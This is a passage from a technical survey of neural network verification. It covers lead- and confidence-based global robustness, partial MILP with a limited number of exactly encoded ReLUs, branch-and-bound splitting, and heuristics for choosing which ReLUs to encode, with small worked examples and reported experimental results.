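This guarantee can be much weaker than the network's actual robustness. If a perturbation can raise every score by 5, then ε must be at least 5, and the guarantee covers only inputs with a lead of more than 10, even if no perturbation changes a class.

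Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen therefore define robustness in terms of the lead. For a class c, a type of perturbation and a lead g > 0, the network is robust if the perturbation never changes the class of an input that the network assigns to c with a lead of at least g. A larger g covers fewer inputs, so the condition is easier to satisfy. The minimal globally robust bound is the smallest g that satisfies it. In one of their examples, the perturbation blackens a 3×3 square at the centre of a digit image, and the bound is the smallest lead that guarantees a "2" will not be reclassified as a "3".

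*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) studies confidence-based global robustness, which uses a probability-like confidence instead of a lead. The confidence is the largest output of the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each class score by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the outputs are positive and add up to 1. For a threshold τ, the original, asymmetric definition requires that if the confidence at v is above τ, every v′ within δ of v has the same class. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, propose a weaker, symmetric definition, which requires the same class only for those v′ whose confidence is also above τ.

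For example, suppose a network is 95% confident that an image shows a dog, and after a few pixels change, it is 60% confident that the image shows a cat. With τ = 80%, this violates the asymmetric definition but not the symmetric one. Athavale and colleagues consider this acceptable if the system rejects classifications below the threshold or refers them to a person. If the system acts on every classification, the asymmetric definition is more relevant.

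A small example, adapted from theirs, shows how much the choice of definition matters. Suppose a network with one input v gives class 1 the score v and class 2 the score 0. Its confidence is above 75% when |v| is above ln 3, or about 1.1. A confident input can be about 1.1 from the class boundary at 0, but two confident inputs in different classes are at least about 2.2 apart. The asymmetric definition therefore holds for δ up to about 1.1 and the symmetric one for δ up to about 2.2.

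The same lead can correspond to different softmax confidences. A lead of ln 3 always means 75% confidence with two classes, but with ten classes it can mean as little as 25%, if the other nine scores are equal. With either kind of threshold, robustness can hold trivially, because any classifier is robust above a threshold it never reaches. How useful a proof is therefore also depends on how many realistic inputs are above the threshold.

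### Lipschitz bounds and monotonicity

A global Lipschitz bound is a number L for which |f(v) − f(v′)| ≤ L‖v − v′‖ for all v and v′ in D. It limits how steep the output can be anywhere in D and implies (δ, Lδ)-global robustness for every δ.

Global robustness for one δ does not imply a small Lipschitz constant L. Suppose an output is flat except for a rise of 0.1 between v = 0 and v = 0.001. It is (0.05, 0.1)-globally robust, because no two inputs give outputs more than 0.1 apart. But the slope reaches 100, so L must be at least 100, and for δ = 0.05 the Lipschitz bound only guarantees that the output changes by at most 5. A Lipschitz bound is useful when no single δ is known in advance, but direct verification can give a much smaller ε when δ is known.

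A network is monotone in an input if raising that input, with the others fixed, never lowers the output. A bank might require a credit score to be monotone in income. Monotonicity restricts the direction of a change in the output but not its size, so the output 1,000v is monotone in v despite being very sensitive to it, and −0.001v is not monotone even though it is very insensitive to v. The property must also hold between any two values of the input, however far apart. *SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2026) groups monotonicity, global robustness and individual fairness as "global relational properties", which are defined over the entire input space.

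### Wide ranges and a second copy

Katz and colleagues say that global robustness is harder to prove than local robustness because the larger domain leaves fewer ReLUs stable and a second copy of the network doubles the number of ReLUs.

A small network from Wang, Huang and Zhu shows both effects. It has two inputs and three ReLUs:

h₁ = ReLU(v₁ + 0.5v₂), h₂ = ReLU(−0.5v₁ + v₂), y = ReLU(h₁ − h₂).

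Interval propagation gives these ranges before each ReLU:

| Value before the ReLU | Within 0.1 of (0.8, 0) | Over [−1, 1]² |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ + 0.5v₂ | [0.65, 0.95], active | [−1.5, 1.5], unstable |
| −0.5v₁ + v₂ | [−0.55, −0.25], inactive | [−1.5, 1.5], unstable |
| h₁ − h₂ | [0.65, 0.95], active | [−1.5, 1.5], unstable |

Near (0.8, 0), the network is the linear function v₁ + 0.5v₂, so a verifier needs no binary variables. Over [−1, 1]², all three ReLUs are unstable, and tighter bounds would not make them stable because the input to each ReLU takes both signs. The three inputs are positive, negative and positive at (0.8, 0), and all three signs are reversed at (−1, 1). A global query needs two copies of the network, so its exact encoding has six binary variables, with 2⁶ = 64 combinations of modes.

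Some local queries are harder. Within 0.1 of (0, 0), all three ReLUs are also unstable, so an exact local encoding needs three binary variables. But only some local queries include such points, while a query over the whole domain always includes them.

Dividing the domain into smaller boxes would make more ReLUs stable, and Katz and colleagues suggest testing the boxes in parallel. The boxes must overlap, or the verifier would miss pairs of inputs on opposite sides of a border. This can work for a network with a few inputs, but even halving the range of every pixel in a 28×28 image would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

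### The effect on branch-and-bound

With more unstable ReLUs, BaB may need more splits on each path before the bound is good enough. If one copy of the network has k unstable ReLUs, two copies have 2k, and the maximum number of cases rises from 2ᵏ to 2²ᵏ. For k = 20, it rises from about a million to about a trillion.

Many of those cases are impossible, however, because nearby inputs usually put a neuron in the same mode. In the example network with δ = 0.1, the first neuron's pre-ReLU value differs by at most 0.15 between the copies. One copy can be active and the other inactive only if both values are within 0.15 of 0. A verifier can use this only if its bounds track the difference between the copies.

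Splitting one ReLU in one copy may also do little to narrow that difference. For the same neuron, the second copy's output minus the first's lies between −0.15 and 0.15. If BaB splits the ReLU in the first copy, the range doesn't change in the active case, because the second copy can also be active and differ by as much as before. In the inactive case, the first output is 0 and the second is between 0 and 0.15, so the range is half as wide. Splitting instead on which copy has the larger value before the ReLU gives the ranges −0.15 to 0 and 0 to 0.15, which halves the width in both cases. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of split in a verifier called SABRE.

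### Evidence from experiments

Liao and colleagues write that for global properties "almost all ReLUs are unstable", and they expect this to produce hard instances. They give no counts or running times for such properties, but experiments by other groups support parts of the argument.

Wang, Huang and Zhu solved the exact two-copy MILP for small networks that predict car fuel consumption. It took 0.8 seconds with 16 hidden neurons and 74 seconds with 32. With 64, neither the MILP nor a later version of Reluplex finished within 24 hours. By contrast, Tjeng and colleagues verified local robustness on networks with thousands of ReLUs in seconds or minutes. The tasks and training differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is very large. These tests do not include a modern GPU-based BaB verifier.

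Fukuda and colleagues measured how the number of unstable ReLUs grows with the input set. They used two copies of a digit classifier, with 2,068 ReLUs in total, and let different shares of the pixels vary. On average, 17 ReLUs were unstable when an eighth of the pixels varied, 83 when half did and 406 when all did. Over the same range, the number of instances solved, out of 45, fell from 41 to 24 for SABRE, and from 39 to 15 and from 40 to 17 for two versions of BaB that split individual ReLUs.

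This confirms that wider input sets make more ReLUs unstable and instances harder, but not that almost all ReLUs become unstable, since even the last figure is only a fifth of the total. The domain in these image tests was a small box around one image, extending at most 12/256 in each direction. "Global" robustness on such a box still compares two free inputs, but it is far from a guarantee for every possible image.

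Fukuda and colleagues also compared the two ways of splitting on instances that a fast approximate verifier had failed to prove. The difference was clearest on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, where the domain came from the original benchmark's operating ranges. SABRE solved 67 instances, while the two versions that split individual ReLUs solved 12 and 9. SABRE also solved more on three of the four image benchmarks.

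On CIFAR-10 it solved 23 instances, fewer than the other two, which solved 28 and 31. It fell behind at the smallest input distance, 1/256, where it solved 5 and the others solved 16 each. At 3/256 it solved 8 and they solved 4 each. Fukuda and colleagues suggest that splitting on differences helps less when the differences are already small, and that the CIFAR-10 network's many unstable ReLUs made each split less effective. Fixing the mode of one neuron in one copy can therefore still be better for some networks and distances.

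## Partial MILP with few binary variables per neuron

Partial MILP computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer. Each computation encodes only a few ReLUs exactly, and these can differ from neuron to neuron. Branch-and-bound instead focuses on the output and splits as many ReLUs as the proof there requires.

### Opening some ReLUs and relaxing the rest

Let X be a set of unstable ReLUs. Liao and colleagues write MILP_X for a model of the network that has one equation for each weighted sum and each stable ReLU, and the four constraints of the exact encoding for each unstable ReLU. The set X determines only which values the mode variable a of an unstable ReLU can take:

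- For a ReLU in X, a must be 0 or 1. The ReLU is "opened", and its encoding is exact.
- For any other unstable ReLU, a can be any number from 0 to 1, which gives the triangle relaxation.

MILP_X is the ordinary LP if X is empty and the full MILP if X contains every unstable ReLU. A solver bounds a neuron's value by minimising and then maximising it subject to MILP_X.

The one-input network from the splitting example also works here. Its input v lies between −2 and 2, its hidden neurons are p = v and q = v − 1, and its output is y = 2.5 − 2p̂ + 3q̂. The true range of y is 0.5 to 2.5.

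| Opened ReLUs | Lower bound on y | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | 4 |
| p | 0.5 | 4 |
| q | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| p and q | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The triangle lies above the graph of the ReLU, so relaxing a ReLU can make its output too large but never too small. Since p̂ has a negative weight in y and q̂ has a positive one, an excess in p̂ lowers only the minimum of y, while an excess in q̂ raises only the maximum. One binary variable is therefore enough to make either bound exact, if it is used for p in the lower bound or q in the upper bound. Encoding q exactly when computing the lower bound would add work for the solver without improving the bound.

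### Why any choice of ReLUs is sound

MILP_X gives valid bounds whichever ReLUs X contains. For any permitted input, we can give every neuron in MILP_X the value it has when the network runs on that input, and set each mode variable to 1 if its ReLU is active and 0 if it is inactive. These values satisfy all the constraints, because a relaxed variable can be 0 or 1 just as a binary one can. MILP_X therefore allows everything the network can do, and possibly more, so its minimum is never above the true minimum and its maximum is never below the true maximum. A badly chosen X can only make the bounds loose or the solver slow.

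Adding a ReLU to X restricts its variable to fewer values, so the bounds either tighten or stay the same. Once X contains every unstable ReLU, the constraints force x̂ = ReLU(x) at each of them. Every solution then corresponds to a real run of the network, so both bounds are exact.

This proof assumes that the solver finishes. If a MILP solver stops early while minimising, it returns the value of the best solution it has found and a proven lower bound on the minimum. Only the lower bound is sound, because a solution with a lower value than the best one found may still exist.

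The proof also assumes exact arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) tested RefinePoly, a verifier that first runs DeepPoly and then builds a MILP for any image that DeepPoly cannot prove robust. On a network with a planted backdoor that depended on 32-bit arithmetic, RefinePoly wrongly reported that 96% of the images were robust. Those false proofs came from its DeepPoly stage, which computes in 64-bit arithmetic. On the remaining four images, it built a MILP and then stopped with an error. More binary variables would not have helped, because they only tighten the model of the idealised network, which leaves out the effects of 32-bit arithmetic.

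### One layer at a time

Since a ReLU's constraints need its LB and UB, Liao and colleagues' algorithm works forward through the network:

1. Compute the range of each neuron in the first hidden layer by interval propagation. This is already exact, because each of these neurons is a weighted sum of inputs that vary independently.
2. For a neuron in the next layer, choose the K earlier ReLUs that matter most for its value. These form X.
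3. Minimise and maximise the neuron's value under MILP_X, using the stored ranges of all earlier neurons, and store the two results as its LB and UB.
4. Once every neuron in the layer has a range, go on to the next layer, and continue until the output.

Since the first ranges are valid and each later one relies only on ranges already proved, every stored range is valid. No neuron depends on another in the same layer, so the solver can process all the neurons in a layer in parallel. Liao and colleagues used 20 processor threads.

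Each improved range helps all the layers after it. Suppose y in the small network is a hidden neuron followed by a ReLU. With the LP range, [−0.5, 4], this ReLU is unstable and its triangle relaxation has a maximum gap of about 0.44. If the verifier opens p when computing the lower bound and q when computing the upper bound, the range becomes [0.5, 2.5] and the ReLU is stable. Later models then need no binary variable for it, and it adds no further error.

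Refined β-CROWN is based on the same reasoning, but it uses full MILPs, which limit it to small networks. Partial MILP makes the computations small enough to carry through to the output.

In the experiment mentioned earlier, Liao and colleagues tested whether the effort on hidden layers is worthwhile. They used partial MILP to compute more exact bounds on layer 2 of a 5×100 network, which led to much narrower ranges in layer 3. Layer 2 is the first layer where LP and partial MILP can differ, so the benefit appears as early as it can. The layer-2 bounds probably matter because most ReLUs stay relaxed when K is small, and encoding a few of them exactly for a layer-3 neuron does not shrink the oversized triangles of the rest.

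Liao and colleagues conclude that solving many small MILPs, one or two per neuron, is better than solving a few MILPs at the output with more opened ReLUs. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, since it compares two ways of bounding layer 2 and does not run the output-only alternative with the same total time. It also measures the width of the ranges, not the number of images proved.

### Worst-case cost

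K binary variables give 2ᴷ combinations of modes, and fixing one combination leaves an LP. For a network with N neurons, the algorithm solves at most about N·2ᴷ LPs, or twice that if we count the minimum and maximum separately. For N = 500 and K = 24, N·2ᴷ is about 8.4 billion. In the worst case, BaB explores out·2ᴺ branches, where out is the number of output neurons. For N = 500, 2ᴺ alone is about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰.

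Both figures are well above what a real run needs. A MILP solver rules out most combinations without solving their LPs. For one digit image on 5×100, Liao and colleagues measured an average of 0.41 seconds per solver call and a maximum of 1.87 seconds. BaB also closes most branches early, and on an easy instance it may need no splits. Partial MILP still has to bound every neuron on such an instance, so the factor N becomes the main contributor to its running time.

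BaB is complete, so its 2ᴺ worst case ends in a definite answer, whereas partial MILP with a fixed K is incomplete and can finish without deciding the instance. If its lower bound on the margin is negative, the corresponding solution may give relaxed ReLUs outputs that no real ReLU would produce. The verifier can run the network on the input from that solution. If the property fails there, the input is a real counterexample; otherwise, the instance remains undecided.

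Raising K until it covers all unstable ReLUs would make the method complete, but the worst case would be N·2ᴺ, usually more than for BaB. A small K is worthwhile only if the resulting bounds are tight enough to prove most properties. Liao and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether they are.

The input set also affects the running time. On the larger digit classifier 6×500, calls for the same image took 1.4 seconds on average at a distance ε of 0.035 and 44.6 seconds at 0.1, and the longest call rose from 3.5 to 310 seconds. An ε of 0.1 is extreme, because it is close to the distance at which counterexamples appear, but the result shows that limiting the number of binary variables doesn't guarantee a short running time when neurons have wide ranges.

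A call with a large X can also take far longer than the rest. On the photograph classifier CNN-B-Adv, calls averaged about 1 second for one difficult image, but a call for an output neuron with around 200 opened ReLUs took 609 seconds.

### What each additional binary variable gains

Liao and colleagues measured the trade-off between time and accuracy on layer 3 of 5×100 for one image. For each neuron, they opened between 0 and 29 ReLUs from layers 1 and 2, starting with those that had the highest scores under their method, and then all 116. They define a neuron's uncertainty as UB − LB and average it over the layer.

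| ReLUs opened per neuron | Time | Average uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 s | 1.76 |
| 10 | 22.5 s | 1.37 |
| 20 | 42 s | 1.15 |
| 24 | 71 s | 1.08 |
| 29 | 373 s | 1.00 |
| 116 (all) | 3,300 s | 0.895 |

Opening all 116 ReLUs reduced the uncertainty by 0.87. The first 20 achieved 71% of that reduction in about 1% of the time. The gain per ReLU shrank from 0.058 for the first opened to 0.019 for the twentieth and 0.015 for the twenty-ninth. The last 87 together contributed only 0.11, or about 0.001 each.

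The time grows unevenly with the number of opened ReLUs. It stayed at about 16 seconds between 3 and 9. From 0 to 20 it rose 16-fold, while the number of mode combinations rose a millionfold. From 21 to 29 it rose almost eightfold, doubling roughly every 2.7 ReLUs. Liao and colleagues attribute the flat part to Gurobi's heuristics, which work well up to about 20 binary variables and less well above 25. They chose to open 21 to 24 ReLUs for this layer.

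These results support a small K, but they come from one layer of one small network. They also depend on the ranking, since with a poor ranking the first 20 of the 116 ReLUs would contribute less of the gain.

### Why not stop a full MILP early?

A full MILP stopped at a time limit still gives sound bounds, so instead of choosing X, a verifier could encode every ReLU exactly and take the bound proven after, say, 20 seconds. Liao and colleagues compared this with partial MILP on one of the deeper layers of 5×100. Both methods used the same ranges for earlier layers, computed by partial MILP, so the full MILP had better constants than it would have had by itself.

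| Method | Time | Average uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Partial, 1 opened | 14 s | 3.23 |
| Partial, 6 opened | 20.9 s | 2.80 |
| Partial, 8 opened | 26.6 s | 2.69 |
| Full, stopped early | 21.1 s | 3.35 |
| Full, stopped early | 406.7 s | 2.80 |
| Full, stopped early | 606.1 s | 2.74 |

The full MILP took about 19 times as long as partial MILP to reach an uncertainty of 2.80. After 21 seconds, its bounds were looser than those partial MILP computed in 14 seconds with one opened ReLU. After ten minutes, they were still looser than partial MILP's bounds with eight opened ReLUs.

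Partial MILP can give tighter bounds than the full MILP when the solver stops before completing the full search. The full MILP's bound is tighter once its search is complete, but until then its proven bound is only as good as that of its weakest open branch. When all ReLUs are encoded exactly, the solver can branch many times on ReLUs that barely affect the target neuron. Partial MILP leaves those ReLUs relaxed. This adds a small permanent error, but the solver can finish the search over the remaining ReLUs.

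The same pattern appeared on the much larger CNN-B-Adv. For one of its output neurons, Liao and colleagues stopped the full MILP at time limits between 100 and 2,000 seconds. Partial MILP gave better bounds at every limit and needed less than a tenth of the time. But opening all 116 ReLUs in layer 3 gave an uncertainty of 0.895, so the full MILP would still give better bounds with unlimited time.

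### Earlier partial encodings

Liao and colleagues present their method as a return to an older idea. They credit Ehlers's 2017 paper with MIPplanet, an early method that chooses its binary variables differently and solves one large MILP instead of many small ones. *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* starts from bounds computed by DeepZ, a fast propagation method, then refines some neurons' bounds with an exact model (MILP) and others with a relaxed one (LP).

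#### Divide and Slide

The closest predecessor is *Divide and Slide* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2020), which computes the range of a network's outputs. It first intersects the ranges from interval propagation with those from ERAN, a toolkit that contains DeepPoly and DeepZ. It then tightens the resulting ranges with LPs and, where LPs are not enough, with MILPs.

The method also handles smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, which no finite number of linear pieces can represent exactly. Huang and colleagues therefore divide a neuron's range into segments, enclose the function in a small polygon over each segment, and use binary variables to select one segment. A single segment gives the LP relaxation, and more segments give a closer fit. Two segments that meet at 0 represent a ReLU exactly.

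In each round, the algorithm goes through the layers in order, selects a fixed percentage of the neurons in each, adds a segment to each one and recomputes its range. To keep the MILPs small, it encodes only a sliding window of the last s layers before the target neuron and represents earlier layers only by their stored ranges. The result is sound because these ranges include every value the earlier layers can produce, but they omit the dependencies between those values.

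In the two-input network that illustrated interval propagation, the hidden neurons p and q both lie in [−4, 4] and satisfy q = −p, and the output is y = −p̂ − q̂. A window that begins at p and q treats them as independent, so it gives y ≥ −8 even with both ReLUs exact, while the true minimum is −4. Huang and colleagues prove that their bounds converge to the exact ones as the number of segments grows, but only if the window reaches back to the input. In Liao and colleagues' method, every MILP includes all the earlier layers, so encoding enough ReLUs exactly always gives the exact range.

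Huang and colleagues tested seven networks with 500 to 87,394 neurons on four images each, measuring the range of the correct class's score. Refinement narrowed this range by 10% to 80% on six of the networks, but by only 2% to 4% on the largest, where they reduced the window from three layers to two. Refinement took 15 minutes to about 5 hours per image. All seven networks contained sigmoids, so these results are weak evidence about pure ReLU networks.

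Refining with LPs alone worked well on a shallow network but did worse than MILP refinement on two deeper ones. This agrees with Liao and colleagues' layer-2 experiment, in which relaxation errors in an early layer widened the ranges in later layers.

The main weakness was that refining one neuron in the last rounds could require a MILP with hundreds of integer variables. On one network, each further round took about as long as the one before, and Huang and colleagues suspect that the solver was removing most of the new variables as irrelevant before searching. They took this as a sign that their ranking was not finding the most important neurons, and named better neuron selection as future work.

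Liao and colleagues describe this method as opening ReLUs only in the layer just before the target, but Huang and colleagues used windows of two or three layers. However, Huang and colleagues did use one list per layer for all targets, whereas Liao and colleagues choose a new set for each neuron.

#### Reopening the same output

*Using Counterexamples to Improve Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and Akshay, 2023) uses failed proofs to choose which neurons to treat exactly. Its tool starts with DeepPoly. If DeepPoly cannot prove the property, the tool looks for the neurons whose approximation caused the failure, removes the approximation for them and tries again. *From Counterexamples to Confidence* (Afzal, 2026) calls these neurons "marked" and finds them with MaxSAT, which searches for values that satisfy as many constraints as possible.

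The loop solves a series of MILP_X problems for the same output, each with a larger X. If every round adds at least one ReLU, the loop must end, at the latest when X contains all the unstable ReLUs and the model is the full MILP. It can therefore decide instances that a fixed K would leave undecided. However, X may become large, and the rounds must run in sequence because each failed proof determines which ReLUs to add next. Liao and colleagues say that these two problems limit the approach to networks with about 500 neurons.

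Afzal, Gupta and Akshay report proofs for several instances on which all the leading tools they tried had failed. But their comparison probably understates what BaB can do. They left out MN-BaB because it needs a GPU, and they suggest that running without a GPU may explain why α,β-CROWN did worse than Marabou in their tests, when it had done better in the 2022 competition.

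## Choosing ReLUs from their bounds and weights

Partial MILP depends on choosing the right ReLUs to encode exactly. The quickest ways to rank them use only the bounds LB and UB, the weights and the biases, all of which the verifier already has.

### The selection problem

Suppose the verifier wants an upper bound on a target neuron z. Liao and colleagues define the improvement from a ReLU as the maximum of z in the plain LP minus its maximum when only that ReLU is encoded exactly. This improvement is never negative. For a lower bound, the improvement is the corresponding increase in the minimum. The selection problem is to find the K ReLUs that together tighten the bound most.

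Computing the exact improvement from opening one ReLU requires solving a MILP with one binary variable, and each candidate ReLU needs a separate MILP. In Liao and colleagues' layer-3 test on the 5×100 digit classifier, opening one ReLU for each neuron took 7.3 seconds. Trying all 116 candidates in turn would take about 14 minutes, while the partial MILPs with 20 opened ReLUs took 42 seconds.

Those 14 minutes would still not identify the best set, since the ReLUs that are best individually may not be the best together. There are about 10²² ways to choose 20 ReLUs out of 116, far too many to try. Verifiers instead give each ReLU a score that estimates its improvement, then open the K ReLUs with the highest scores.

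### Wide ranges and large gaps

In *Divide and Slide*, Huang and colleagues rank each neuron by the width of its range, UB − LB, divided by the number of segments it already has. In fully connected layers, they also multiply this score by the neuron's weight in the next layer. Each round refines the top 20% of neurons in every fully connected layer and the top 0.05% in every convolutional layer.

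Liao and colleagues simplify this rule for comparison with their own. For a ReLU in the layer just before the target, the score becomes

|W|·(UB − LB),

where W is the weight from the ReLU to the target. ReLUs further back have no direct weight to the target, so this version cannot score them.

A ReLU with a wide input range can have a small relaxation error. The range [−0.1, 3.9] is twice as wide as [−1, 1], but the largest gap between its triangle and the ReLU is only about 0.1, compared with 0.5 for [−1, 1]. The score can therefore favour a ReLU that is almost stable.

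Wang, Huang and Zhu's verifier for global robustness scores each ReLU by the largest gap between it and its linear relaxation, −UB·LB/(UB − LB). It gives exact encodings to the highest-scoring neurons, up to 30 per layer in digit classifiers and half of all neurons in the small networks that predict fuel consumption.

This score measures how large the error can be, but not whether the error reaches the target. A ReLU gets the same score for every target, even a target it doesn't affect. The advantage is that a single ranking works for all targets.

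### Scores borrowed from branch-and-bound

BaB verifiers face a similar choice each time they split a ReLU. The ideal method, full strong branching, bounds both cases of every possible split and picks the best split. This takes too long on large networks, so BaBSR and FSB estimate the result. Bunel and colleagues introduced BaBSR, and De Palma, Bunel and colleagues developed FSB from it in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021). Liao and colleagues adapted both scores to partial MILP and call the adapted versions global scoring (GS).

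#### Estimating the effect on the target

GS first estimates how strongly each ReLU's output affects the target. For an upper bound on z, this estimate λ is computed backwards from z:

- For a ReLU in the layer just before z, λ is its weight into z.
- For an earlier ReLU, λ is a sum over the neurons it feeds. Each of these neurons contributes the weight into it, times r, times its own λ.

Here r is the slope of the triangle's upper line,

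r = UB/(UB − LB).

The value of r lies between 0 and 1 for an unstable ReLU. For a stable ReLU, r is 1 if the ReLU is always active and 0 if it is always inactive.

For a lower bound, the recursion starts from the negated weights. In both cases, a positive λ means the bound becomes looser if the ReLU's output is too large. Since the triangle allows outputs that are too large but never too small, opening a ReLU should help only if its λ is positive.

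One backward pass gives λ for every ReLU. If the neurons have no biases, the GS score of an unstable ReLU is its largest gap times max(λ, 0). GS therefore combines Wang, Huang and Zhu's measure of the error with an estimate of how much of that error reaches the target.

#### The bias terms

With a bias b on the ReLU's own neuron, the two scores are

s_SR = |r·LB·max(λ, 0) + max(0, λb) − rλb|

s_FSB = |r·LB·max(λ, 0) + min(0, λb) − rλb|.

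The first term is minus the largest gap times max(λ, 0), because r·LB = UB·LB/(UB − LB). The other two terms come from Wong and Kolter's fast bound, which BaBSR approximates. Like Fast-Lin, their method encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines of slope r.

Splitting the ReLU changes this slope to 0 in the inactive case and 1 in the active case. The slope multiplies the neuron's value, which is a weighted sum plus b. Following the change through the weighted sum would take extra backward passes for every candidate, so the scores count only its effect on the b term. Bunel and colleagues justify this by observing that the gap and bias terms usually dominate when the weights in each layer have similar magnitudes.

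If G is the largest gap, the estimated tightening of the bound is

- G·max(λ, 0) + rλb in the inactive case
- G·max(λ, 0) + rλb − λb in the active case.

From the two formulas, s_SR is the absolute value of the smaller of these estimates, and s_FSB is the absolute value of the larger. De Palma and colleagues say that s_FSB favours splits that improve both cases, which would suggest the opposite.

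The full FSB method has a second step that does favour such splits. FSB uses the scores only to choose at most two candidates per layer, one with the highest s_FSB and one with the highest G·max(λ, 0), a backup score. It then bounds both cases for each candidate and chooses the split whose weaker case has the best bound. GS drops this step because Liao and colleagues consider it unsuited to partial MILP. GS therefore relies on rough estimates and doesn't check them before the solver starts.

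#### The scores on a small network

The network used earlier to explain splitting and partial MILP shows how the scores differ. Its hidden neurons are p = v and q = v − 1, with ranges [−2, 2] and [−3, 1], and its output is y = 2.5 − 2p̂ + 3q̂.

| | p, lower bound | q, lower bound | p, upper bound | q, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True improvement | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Weight times width | 8 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
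| Largest gap | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| s_SR | 2 | 2.25 | 0 | 1.5 |
| s_FSB | 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 4.5 |
| G·max(λ, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 |

The first two scores do not depend on the sign of the weight, so they rank p and q the same way for both bounds, and that ranking is wrong for one of them. Both GS scores rank p and q correctly for the upper bound, but for the lower bound s_SR ranks q first, although opening q does not improve that bound.

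The bias causes this mistake. For the lower bound, q has λ = −3 and b = −1, so the estimates are 0.75 for the inactive case and −2.25 for the active case. The active-case estimate would mean that the split loosens the bound by 2.25, but taking the absolute value gives q a high score.

Liao and colleagues write that both GS scores are 0 for a ReLU just before the target if its weight has the wrong sign, but the formulas give 0 only if the neuron has no bias. A partial MILP includes the bias exactly in the equation for each weighted sum, so the bias itself adds no relaxation error. The backup score G·max(λ, 0) omits the bias and ranks the ReLUs correctly for both bounds here, but Liao and colleagues adapted only s_SR and s_FSB.

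### What the scores cannot see

Even without biases, GS can be wrong when other ReLUs lie between the candidate and the target. Liao and colleagues show this with a chain a → b → z, where the output of a enters b with weight c and the output of b enters z with weight d. Both a and b have the range [−1, 1] and no bias, and the verifier computes an upper bound on z.

For both ReLUs, r = 1/2 and the largest gap is 1/2. The recursion gives λ = d for b and λ = cd/2 for a, so the score of a is cd/4 if cd is positive and 0 otherwise.

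The true improvement depends on the LP solution that maximises z. If a equals x in that solution, the triangle allows a's output to be too large by up to (1 − |x|)/2, which is 1/2 at x = 0 and 0 at either end of the range. In the cases below, other neurons also feed b, and opening a changes only a's output and the values that depend on it. If the solver can shift the rest of the solution too, the improvement may be smaller.

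**When cd is negative**, a larger output from a would lower z, because it lowers b's output when d is positive and raises it when d is negative. The LP therefore already sets a's output to the lowest value the triangle allows, which is the exact ReLU value. Opening a changes nothing, so the score of 0 is correct.

When c and d are both positive, the LP maximises z by putting both outputs on the upper lines of their triangles. Encoding a exactly lowers b by c times the excess. Since b's upper line has slope 1/2, its output falls by half that amount, and z falls by cd/2 times the excess. The improvement lies between 0 and cd/4, so the score is an upper limit on it.

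**When c and d are both negative**, the LP again makes the output of a too large, because this lowers b. A smaller output from b now raises z, so the LP puts b's output on the lower side of its triangle, where it equals the exact ReLU value. Opening a raises b by |c| times the excess. If b is still negative afterwards, its output stays at 0 and the improvement is 0. If b was already positive, its output rises by the full amount, and the improvement can reach cd/2, twice the score.

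With weights of size 1, the score and the improvement compare as follows:

| c, d | a in the LP | b in the LP | Score | True improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 1 | any | any | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1, 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| −1, −1 | 0 | −0.7 | 0.25 | 0 |
| −1, −1 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| −1, −1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The last three rows differ only in the value of b. GS is the same for all three because it is calculated as if b always passed on a fraction r of any change. That is correct when b's output is on the upper line. When the output is on the lower side, b passes on none of the change while inactive and all of it while active.

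The error can be larger than a factor of two. If b had the range [−9, 1], r would be 0.1, and the score could be a tenth of the true improvement. The errors would multiply across several such ReLUs in a row.

A score of 0 is also unreliable when neuron a feeds more than one neuron. Suppose a feeds b with c = d = 1, and also feeds a second neuron b′, with the same range as b, along a path with weights 1 and −1. The two paths cancel in the recursion, so λ = 0 and a scores 0. But if b′ is well below 0 in the LP solution, it stays inactive, and only the path through b matters. Opening neuron a can then improve the bound by 0.25.

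Overestimating a ReLU's importance wastes one of the K binary variables, while underestimating it can leave an important ReLU relaxed. Avoiding both errors requires knowing which modes the later ReLUs take where z is largest, and the bounds and weights alone do not determine those modes.

### Choosing one split or a whole set

These weaknesses matter less in BaB, where the verifier chooses one ReLU at a time. After each split, BaBSR sets the split ReLU's LB or UB to 0, which makes its r 1 or 0. It then updates the bounds on other neurons and computes new scores for each case, so the estimates use more known modes as the search goes deeper. A poor choice leads to extra splits, but the verifier can still split the right ReLU later.

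Partial MILP chooses all K ReLUs before the solver starts, when none of those modes is known. If the score misses an important ReLU, that ReLU's error remains in the bound no matter how long the solver runs.

Scoring ReLUs one by one also doesn't measure their combined effect. In the chain with c = d = 1, suppose a is 0 in the LP solution and the other inputs to b add up to 0. The relaxed output of a is then 0.5, so b = 0.5, the relaxed output of b is 0.75, and z = 0.75. Encoding only one of the two ReLUs exactly lowers z to 0.5, an improvement of 0.25, while encoding both lowers it to 0, an improvement of 0.75. A single ranking can't account for this, but BaB can because it scores the remaining ReLU again after its first split.

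The two tasks also need different kinds of accuracy. A branching score has to work across many cases with different modes, while a selection score has to find the ReLUs that loosen one particular bound. In one test, Liao and colleagues fixed the set of opened ReLUs and changed only the order in which Gurobi branched on them. Gurobi was faster with the order from GS than with the order from their solution-aware score, even though the latter is better at choosing the set. They explain that a score based on one solution is accurate for only one branch of the search.

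## Choosing ReLUs from the solution of a linear program

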